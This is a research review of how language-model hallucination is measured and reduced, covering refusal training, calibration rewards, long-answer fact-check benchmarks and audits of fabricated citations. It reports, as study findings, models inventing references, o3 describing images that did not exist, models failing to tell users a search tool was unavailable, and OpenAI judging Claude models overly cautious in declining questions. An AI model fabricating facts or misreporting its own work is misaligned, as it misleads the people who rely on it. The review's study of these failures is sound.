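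Training lowered the refusal rate of all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 30% to 8% on a set of word problems. The paper's main figure, a drop of more than 80%, is relative to the refusal rates before training, which were only about 0 to 20%.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and rewarded the answer "I don't know" on those. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

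| Model | Refused, word problems | Refused, factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in training, and refused about 90% of unanswerable questions when the share was 30%. But at a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

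The experiment is good evidence of cause and effect because it compares the same models before and after training, and changing the rewarded examples largely reversed the result. It is weaker evidence that the models learned "to reason about their own uncertainty", as Shi and colleagues put it. All the answerable tests were in mathematics. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused nearly every factual question would also have scored 99%. Some of the refusals that training rewarded may have been mistaken, because about 13% of o3-mini's edits failed a manual check.

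### Why other reasoning models appeared to improve

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, reached a more favorable conclusion about some released models. They compared reasoning models with non-reasoning versions, usually the models developers had started from. Reasoning models trained with both supervised fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning were more accurate than their non-reasoning versions. Most of those trained with only one of the two were less accurate. The table gives both models' accuracy for six of the twelve comparisons.

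| Reasoning training | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
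| Fine-tuning only | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, but accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. By their measure, o3 would count as an improvement over o1 because its accuracy on PersonQA was 12 points higher, even though its hallucination rate was twice as high. Some of the errors they counted also weren't false statements. For example, one model trained only by reinforcement learning repeated the same sentence until it ran out of space and never gave an answer.

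Yao and colleagues' calibration results are more informative. They measured a model's confidence by the agreement among its ten answers to each question. ECE fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both training stages, and rose for three models that had only one. The largest increase was for Qwen3-14B, from 0.110 to 0.183. They also report that a classifier predicted correctness from the models' internal states less accurately after single-stage training. However, nearly all the classifier accuracies in the table are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, so the table probably contains a mistake.

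Since Yao and colleagues didn't train the models themselves, differences in data and training length could explain part of the pattern. One review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), cites them as consistently finding more hallucination in reasoning models, but they didn't find this for models with both stages. Another, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), more accurately describes the question as open for such models.

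### More reasoning from the same model

Another way to isolate the effect of reasoning is to vary how long the same model reasons before answering. *HalluWorld* (2026) did this with questions about artificial grid worlds whose true state the researchers knew. GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 4.8% of questions with reasoning off and on 4.8% to 5.0% with low, medium or high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to between 7.7% and 8.1% with it. Nearly all of Claude's increase came from questions about cause and effect, where the rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the highest effort.

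*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about invented terms and entities. Reasoning models were more likely than others to abstain when asked whether such a thing existed, but they hallucinated more when asked for details such as its meaning, date or place. Longer reasoning didn't increase hallucination. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort, although at medium and high effort it often ran past the length limit before finishing.

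Reasoning effort can matter more on obscure facts. In the AA-Omniscience results, GPT-5.2 gave more right answers and more wrong ones at its highest setting than at medium, a pattern similar to that of o3 compared with o1. A longer search of memory may turn up an answer that seems plausible enough to give but is still unreliable. Across these tests, however, the effect of effort is small or inconsistent. The behavior a model learned in training seems to matter more than how long it reasons about a question.

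### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, gives an answer, analyzes how uncertain it is and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

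The second term is the Brier score. A wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81, but a wrong answer at 10% confidence earns only −0.01. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

As with any Brier score, the best policy is to state a confidence $q$ equal to the probability $p$ that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, ordinary training gives an expected reward of 0.3 whatever confidence the model states. Under RLCR, the expected reward is −0.27 if the model states 90% and 0.09 if it states 30%.

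The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, the expected loss on that answer would be 0.21, but the model could avoid any loss by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. A logarithmic score would have the same problem even with the correctness term, because its penalties have no limit. At a 30% chance of being correct, an honest answer would have an expected reward of −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would receive 0.

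Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train the Qwen2.5-7B base model on questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested the model on held-out HotpotQA questions and six other benchmarks, including SimpleQA and mathematics tests.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tests | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
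|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness had an ECE equal to its error rate on both sets of tests, and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that stated about 100% confidence in every answer would produce these results. Its ECE on HotpotQA was still lower than the base model's, but only because it answered more questions correctly. RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point and produced confidence scores that helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When training used mathematics problems instead, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy.

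The comparison somewhat favors RLCR, because the correctness-only model was not trained to state its confidence. A fairer comparison is with a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. It achieved an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, only a little worse than RLCR, and 0.24 on the other tests, but it required running two models. Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward rather than the extra analysis. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

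RLCR doesn't teach a model to decline to answer, because "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0. An answer with even a small probability $p$ of being correct earns $p^2$ on average if the model reports $p$ as its confidence. Software could withhold answers below a chosen confidence, but this would work less well outside the training domain, where the ECE of 0.21 is still high. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

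### Did the regression last?

The regression in o3 and o4-mini did not extend to all reasoning models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI ran its own tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in most cases with reasoning turned on. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) reports that the Claude models declined as many as 70% of the questions in the hallucination tests, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and hallucinated more. OpenAI considered the Claude models too cautious to be very useful, but the Claude results show that a reasoning model can abstain often.

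OpenAI's next generation reversed the regression most clearly in its small model. On SimpleQA without web access, OpenAI reported an accuracy of 24% for o4-mini and 22% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, but the share of wrong answers fell from 75% to 26%. The full-sized GPT-5-thinking improved much less over o3. Accuracy rose from 54% to 55%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 46% to 40%. When GPT-5-thinking didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining about 89% of the time.

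The PersonQA result is hard to trace in later models because the hallucination sections of the GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra system cards don't include that test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors in these conversations than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason. But as with Humanity's Last Exam, choosing cases that older models got wrong makes newer models look better by comparison.

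The card's other relevant test, derived from the broken-tools test from GPT-5, gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention in its final message that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI has thus kept reducing the kind of fabrication that led o3 to describe missing images.

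Guessing at obscure facts has been more persistent. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 guessed about as often as GPT-5. According to figures hugobowne reproduced in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%. If the remaining 27% were wrong, it guessed about two thirds of the time when it lacked the answer. Google's Gemini 4 models had very low guessing rates, which shows that reasoning models can avoid this behavior, but not all developers have trained theirs to do so.

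## Fact-checks of long answers

Since 2023, researchers have mostly checked chatbots' long answers, such as explanations and summaries, claim by claim against outside evidence. By this method, newer models make fewer errors, but error rates for the same model range from about 1% to nearly 90%, depending on the questions and on what counts as support.

### FActScore and biographies

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. It excluded replies in which the system declined to answer. Annotators split each remaining biography into claims with one piece of information each. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" makes four claims: where she was born, when she was born, that she won two Nobel Prizes, and that both were in physics. The last is false because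 one was in chemistry, so the sentence has a factual precision of 75%. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

Other annotators labeled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. A system's score is its average factual precision over the biographies it wrote. The method assumes that all claims matter equally, that no one could reasonably dispute whether a source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

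| System | Requests answered | Claims per biography | Score | Without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26 | 42.5% | about 49% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 35 | 58.3% | about 65% |
| Perplexity AI (with search) | 90.7% | 41 | 71.5% | about 85% |

The last column is calculated from the published label counts. These counts show that irrelevant claims lowered the score as much as unsupported ones. This matters most for Perplexity AI, which often copied unrelated material from its search results.

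An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 such claims from Perplexity AI, only 13 directly contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven were mostly claims that Wikipedia should have mentioned if they were true, and four were marked unsupported because of mistakes in Wikipedia or by the annotators.

All three systems did worse on less well-known people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often to 16% for those mentioned least, as the theory of rarely seen facts would predict. Precision also fell toward the end of each biography, partly because biographies tend to start with well-known facts such as nationality and profession.

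### Replacing the human checkers

Checking one biography cost about $4, so Min and colleagues automated the process. One language model split the text into claims, a search program found relevant Wikipedia passages, and a second model judged whether each claim was true.

ChatGPT ranked the three systems correctly only when it was given the passages. When it judged the claims from memory, it accepted 82% of InstructGPT's and 90% of ChatGPT's, and it ranked Perplexity AI last. The automatic version that came closest to the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT was within 1.4 percentage points for both, but it was 9.9 points off for Perplexity AI. An average score can also be accurate when many individual judgments are wrong, because the errors can cancel out.

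Min and colleagues then tested 12 models on biographies of 500 more people. Precision rose with size in both families tested at more than one size, Alpaca (7, 13 and 65 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 and 13 billion). Training also mattered, since among models with 7 billion parameters, Alpaca and Vicuna scored about 40%, MPT-Chat 30% and StableLM 17%. All 12 models were less precise than biographies written by people.

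Precision doesn't measure how much a reader learns. The small Alpaca and Vicuna models both had about 40% precision, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography (roughly 7 true and 10 false), while Vicuna made about 46 (roughly 18 true and 28 false). GPT-4 and ChatGPT also had similar precision, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography to ChatGPT's 37 and abstained slightly less often.

### LongFact, SAFE and F1@K

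LongFact (2024) extended these tests beyond biographies with prompts about specific objects, such as people and places, and about broader concepts. Its automatic checker, SAFE, uses a language model to split an answer into claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, the model writes a Google query, reads the short extracts in the search results, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

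SAFE reads only these extracts, so it can miss evidence further down a page or accept a claim because of an ambiguous phrase. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared SAFE's verdicts with those of two postgraduate students on about 120 claims about research papers. SAFE agreed with the students' consensus 94.0% of the time on whether the cited work was correct, but only 81.8% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. The sample is small, and its claims are technical, so SAFE may do better on LongFact's easier topics.

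Changing the evidence source can also affect the results. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a version of SAFE that searches Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported claims, which determine the error rate, correlated at only 0.82.

LongFact's main measure, F1@K, rewards both precision and detail. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in an answer, $N$ the number of unsupported ones, and $K$ the number of supported claims a reader is assumed to want. Then

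$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

The score is zero if $S = 0$. When $S$ is below $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{S+N+K}$$

Suppose a short answer makes 20 claims, 19 of them supported, and a long one makes 100 claims, 75 of them supported. The short answer has a precision of 95% and the long one 75%.

| $K$ | Short answer | Long answer |
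|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 178 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

The short answer still scores slightly higher at $K = 24$ (0.864 against 0.857), but the long one scores higher from $K = 25$ on. A small $K$ therefore suits someone who wants a brief, dependable answer, and a large one suits someone collecting material to check later.

With a large $K$, the measure also rewards guessing, as SimpleQA's F-score does. At $K = 64$, adding any claim with more than about a 23% chance of being right would raise the short answer's expected score.

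Something similar happened with real models. According to Bang and colleagues, larger models generally scored higher on LongFact, and GPT-4 Turbo came first, with 95.0 at $K = 64$ and 66.4 at $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 at $K = 64$. These scores imply that Haiku gave roughly 40 supported claims per answer and GPT-4 Turbo more than 90. Larger models therefore score higher on F1@K partly because they write more, and not necessarily because a larger share of what they write is true.

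### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

For GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI used prompts from both LongFact and FActScore, but with a different checker. Its reasoning model o3 listed the relevant claims in each answer, then searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. The table gives error rates as a percentage of claims, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Each cell lists the rates for LongFact concepts, LongFact objects and FActScore biographies, in that order.

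| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9, 1.1, 5.6 | not reported |
| o3 | 5.9, 7.9, 24.2 | 4.5, 5.1, 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3, 9.6, 37.7 | 3.1, 4.1, 5.1 |
| GPT-5-main | 0.8, 1.3, 6.9 | not reported |
| GPT-5-thinking | 1.1, 1.4, 3.7 | 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 0.9, 1.8, 3.7 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |

OpenAI emphasized that GPT-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. But without search, GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5-thinking on both LongFact sets. GPT-5-main, GPT-4o's direct successor, did slightly worse than GPT-4o on LongFact's objects set and on biographies. On these tests, GPT-5 mostly reversed o3's regression. Only GPT-5-thinking and its mini version improved on GPT-4o, and only on biographies.

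These error rates don't account for answer length. GPT-5-thinking-mini did as well as the full model on biographies, even though it answered far fewer SimpleQA questions correctly. It may have made fewer or safer claims, and the number of supported claims per answer would show whether it did.

The biography results also can't be compared directly with the 2023 scores. Min and colleagues chose people of widely varying fame and counted a relevant claim as unsupported if annotators couldn't find it in Wikipedia, whereas o3 could search the whole web and mark a claim as "unsure".

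OpenAI also tested prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with search available. The share of claims with an error was 26% lower for GPT-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for GPT-5-thinking than for o3. The share of responses with at least one major error was 44% and 78% lower, respectively. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here* gives rates of 20.6% for GPT-4o, 11.6% for GPT-5-main, 22% for o3 and 4.8% for GPT-5-thinking. The article presents these as shares of claims, but they match OpenAI's reductions for responses. The automatic grader's verdicts matched those of human checkers on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI found that the grader was usually more accurate when they differed.

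### From GPT-5 to the GPT-6 models

OpenAI has kept publishing long-answer results since GPT-5, but it has changed the tests. AIgazine reports figures from the GPT-5.2 system card, again for prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

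The reduction of roughly 30% to 40% highlighted in the article is close to the improvement over GPT-5.1, which had done worse than GPT-5. Compared with GPT-5, the reductions were smaller, at 27% for incorrect claims and 21% for responses with a major error. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of major errors was 7.3% in this evaluation but 4.8% at its own release, so the prompts, the grader or the model must have changed. Combining the two sets of results would therefore give a false trend.

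Claimer's *Public evidence library* lists two results from OpenAI for GPT-5.5 Instant, the default ChatGPT model at its release. The model made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

OpenAI used flagged conversations again for GPT-6 Astra. It reported how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had flagged. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially likely to cause hallucinations, so error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

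That warning probably applies to a figure in Blake's *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (2026), which reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model OpenAI released in October 2026, cut factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7% at low reasoning effort. The article doesn't name the test or the earlier model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents the model as a significant step up from GPT-5.6 Terra, and the contents of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) list only one test under "Hallucinations", the one with flagged conversations. So GPT-5.6 Terra probably made at least one error in 53.6% of its responses to these conversations, and GPT-6.1 Terra in 16.7%.

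If so, the drop is large, but Blake is wrong to treat 16.7% as the minimum error rate to expect in ordinary use. Testing on older models' errors also favors newer models, and the error rate per response is much higher than the rate per claim. If each of 20 claims had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 18% of responses would contain an error.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even for models that can search the web. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each answer, another language model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation, for a total of three turns. Every question includes a request to cite sources for factual claims.

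For the first three subjects, the checker extracts cited claims, then searches for each source and, where possible, reads its full text. A claim counts as a hallucination if the citation is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when they must have answers that don't change. For programming, the whole response counts as a hallucination if it uses any package or function that doesn't exist.

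The checker agreed with the two students on 97.0% of citations and on 87.9% of judgments about whether the source supported the claim. Fan and colleagues limited costs by using 100 opening questions for each of the first three subjects and checking at most five claims per answer. The table shows hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Average | Research | Medical | Legal | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
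| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 46.9 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 38.2 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 30.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 |

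Newer and larger models did better here too. GPT-5.2-thinking's average error rate was 11 points lower than GPT-5-thinking's, and Opus's was almost 20 points lower than Haiku's. GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 in both HalluHard and OpenAI's tests, but error rates were far higher on HalluHard. Without search, GPT-5-thinking had an error rate of about 1% on LongFact and 87% on HalluHard's research questions.

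### Why the rates are so much higher

Obscure topics explain part of the difference, but they can't be the main explanation. LongFact covers subjects that many websites describe, while half of HalluHard's research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The other half come from papers with more than 1,000 citations. If both halves produced about the same number of claims, GPT-5-thinking must have hallucinated in at least 75% of its claims about the well-known papers to reach 87% overall.

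Errors carried over from earlier turns also contribute to hallucination rates. On questions that required citations, rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared. But GPT-5-thinking averaged 87%, so its first-turn rate must have been at least about 62%, even if every claim it made in the second and third turns was a hallucination. In programming, rates fell over the conversation because follow-up questions usually concerned a narrower problem.

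The effect of length depends on how the test counts errors. In programming, an error can make the whole response count as a hallucination, and a longer response has more chances to contain one. In the other subjects, the test checks a fixed number of claims per answer, which removes this direct effect, but more detailed answers may still contain riskier claims. On legal questions, raising Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high increased the number of extracted claims from 1,184 to 1,454, while the hallucination rate stayed at about 45%. GPT-5.2 also produced more claims at high effort than with reasoning off, but its rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%.

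The citation requirement probably matters most. On LongFact, a claim passes if the checker finds support for it anywhere on the web, whereas on HalluHard even a true claim fails if the model attributes it to a source that doesn't contain it. Without search, 28.1% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims about research had a wrong reference, but 73.8% lacked support in the source it cited. Titles and summaries of papers appear in training data much more often than the details of their contents, so a model may learn that a paper exists without learning what it found.

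In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often when asked about invented papers and artworks than about real but little-known ones. Slight exposure to a real paper in training may be enough to make a model guess. Models also abstained much less often in long answers than in short ones.

Search eliminated most wrong references but a smaller share of unsupported claims. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search, and its rate of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, wrong references fell to 6.4%, but 51.6% of claims still lacked support in the cited source. Fan and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because it cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers. Many of these papers were available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't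 open from the search results, so GPT could find the right paper but not read it.

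## Audits of references and case citations that chatbots write

References are easier to check than most claims in a long answer, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper or court case exists. Even so, some of the references that chatbots invent have reached published papers and court filings. Chatbots may also make less obvious errors, such as giving the wrong year or page numbers for a real work, or citing a real work for a claim it doesn't support.

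Chatbots can cite real works that don't support the text far more often than they invent works, as they did on HalluHard's research questions. Most audits check only whether a work exists and whether its details are right, so a low fabrication rate doesn't mean that the references back up the text.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In the best-known audit, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the same week of April 2023. They had both models write short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year college essays, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. Each prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. Walters and Wilder then searched databases, library catalogs and publishers' websites for all 636 cited works. They counted a work as real if they found one with the same or nearly the same title and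 authors.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated, all works | 55% | 18% |
| Fabricated, journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Fabricated, books | 23% | 8% |
| Fabricated, book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real works cited with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |

These figures mean that about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of substantive errors. GPT-3.5's papers averaged 5.3 references, of which 2.9 were fabricated, while GPT-4's averaged 9.9, of which 1.8 were fabricated, so GPT-4 didn't improve by citing less. The lack of progress on book chapters is weak evidence because the two models cited only 33 chapters between them.

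Nearly all the fabricated articles named a real journal, which made them look legitimate. Most errors in references to real works were in numbers, such as dates, volumes and pages. All the works were at least broadly relevant to the topic, but Walters and Wilder didn't check whether each one supported the sentence that cited it.

The gain was smaller on a more specialized task. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) used 11 systematic reviews about the shoulder's rotator cuff. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question that meet set criteria. They gave each review's criteria to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard and asked for matching randomized trials. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

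By this rule, 39.6% of GPT-3.5's references were hallucinated, 28.6% of GPT-4's and 91.4% of Bard's. The 11-point difference between the GPT models could be due to chance, because GPT-3.5 produced only 139 references and GPT-4 only 119. The paper's total of 471 includes the 109 references in the original reviews. Four titles in one list from Bard began with the same nine words about preventing bleeding with tranexamic acid. The researchers also tried each prompt with and without a minimum number of papers and kept whichever version produced more references, which may have led to more invented references.

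Many of the real papers didn't fit the request either. Only 39% of GPT-3.5's and 49% of GPT-4's were randomized studies. GPT-4 found about 14% of the trials that the human reviewers had included, and Bard found none.

### Repeating the 2023 test on newer models

Researchers still cite these results, although developers have replaced the models many times. Queen and Zou (2026) measured how quickly such findings go out of date in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated each experiment on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They scaled the results so that 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has gone. For each finding, they then fitted a trend line over the models' release dates and counted the finding as expired if the line was at 0.2 or below on 30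 September 2026.

By that rule, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted, and 3 had grown stronger. Most of the expired findings were capability failures, such as miscounting letters or missing facts in the middle of a long document. The findings that persisted or grew stronger mostly concerned preferences and judgment, such as the tendency of models to favor their own answers when grading.

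Reference fabrication was among the earlier findings that no longer held when Queen and Zou gave the 2023 prompts to recent models. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated references, though some other models still did. Turner (2026), in the blog post *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the study's results as showing fabrication rates at or close to zero for the leading models.

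An expired finding can still hold for some models, because the rule applies to the trend line for the whole group. If the original effect is GPT-3.5's fabrication rate of 55%, the line only has to fall 44 points, to 11%. GPT-4's rate was already 37 points lower in 2023, at 18%. The line can reach 11% when the best models fabricate almost no references but the weakest still invent many.

The 2023 topics were also deliberately broad, and models have seen far more text about Stonehenge than about most research subjects. Two related findings in the study, on invented software packages and on hallucinations about niche subjects, had weakened but still held. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* tested GPT-4o on psychiatric disorders and found that familiarity made a large difference. The fabrication rate was 6% for major depression and 28% to 29% for less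 well-known disorders, according to Naser (2026) in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*.

Newer models can also do badly on specialized subjects. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covers 300 references on neurocritical care from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. Of these, 28.3% matched no existing publication, and 55.0% contained at least one inaccuracy. The paper calls the larger figure the hallucination rate. It equals GPT-3.5's fabrication rate from 2023, but comparing the two would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed. The figure comparable to GPT-3.5's is 28.3%, which combines three models that may have performed very differently.

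Access to a search system probably matters too. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every tool except OpenEvidence returned some invented references. OpenEvidence is a medical tool that may look up papers in existing databases instead of generating the references itself.

### How the matching rule changes the rate

Naser carried out a much larger audit, with 69,557 references from ten models in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models were mostly small or mid-sized, without the developers' flagship or specialized reasoning models. At this scale, software had to do the checking. It searched three databases for each reference and scored the best match:

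$$\text{score} = 60t + 20a + 20y$$

Here $t$ is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined, $a$ is the overlap between the authors, and $y$ is the agreement between the years, each on a scale from 0 to 1. References with 80 points or more counted as real. The main results treat all others as hallucinated, including those with 65 to 79 points, which the paper labels "probable" matches. The table shows the rates under this strict rule and under a lenient one that accepts probable matches. The last column follows from the published counts.

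| Model | References | Hallucinated, strict | Hallucinated, lenient | Number, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% | 1,305 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% | 331 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% | 587 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% | 1,490 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 1,559 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% | 1,610 |
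| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% | 958 |

The strict rule rejects many real papers. Suppose a model leaves out a subtitle and gives only 7 of a title's 12 words, but gets the authors and year right. Then $t$ is 7/12, the score is 75, and the reference counts as hallucinated. Probable matches make up 58.3% of the references that the strict rule rejects. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini look up 75 of these matches on the web, and it found that 71 were real. Accepting all probable matches lowers the overall hallucination rate from 41.7% to 17.4%.

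The rule can also be too lenient. A reference with a real title and year but entirely wrong authors scores exactly 80, so it counts as real. Walters and Wilder also required the authors to match.

The two trends between generations keep their direction under the lenient rule but become much smaller. The improvement from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini falls from 34 percentage points to 7, and the increase between the Haiku models falls from 8 points to less than 4. The larger model still does better in both pairs that differ in size (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini; Llama 4 Scout and Maverick).

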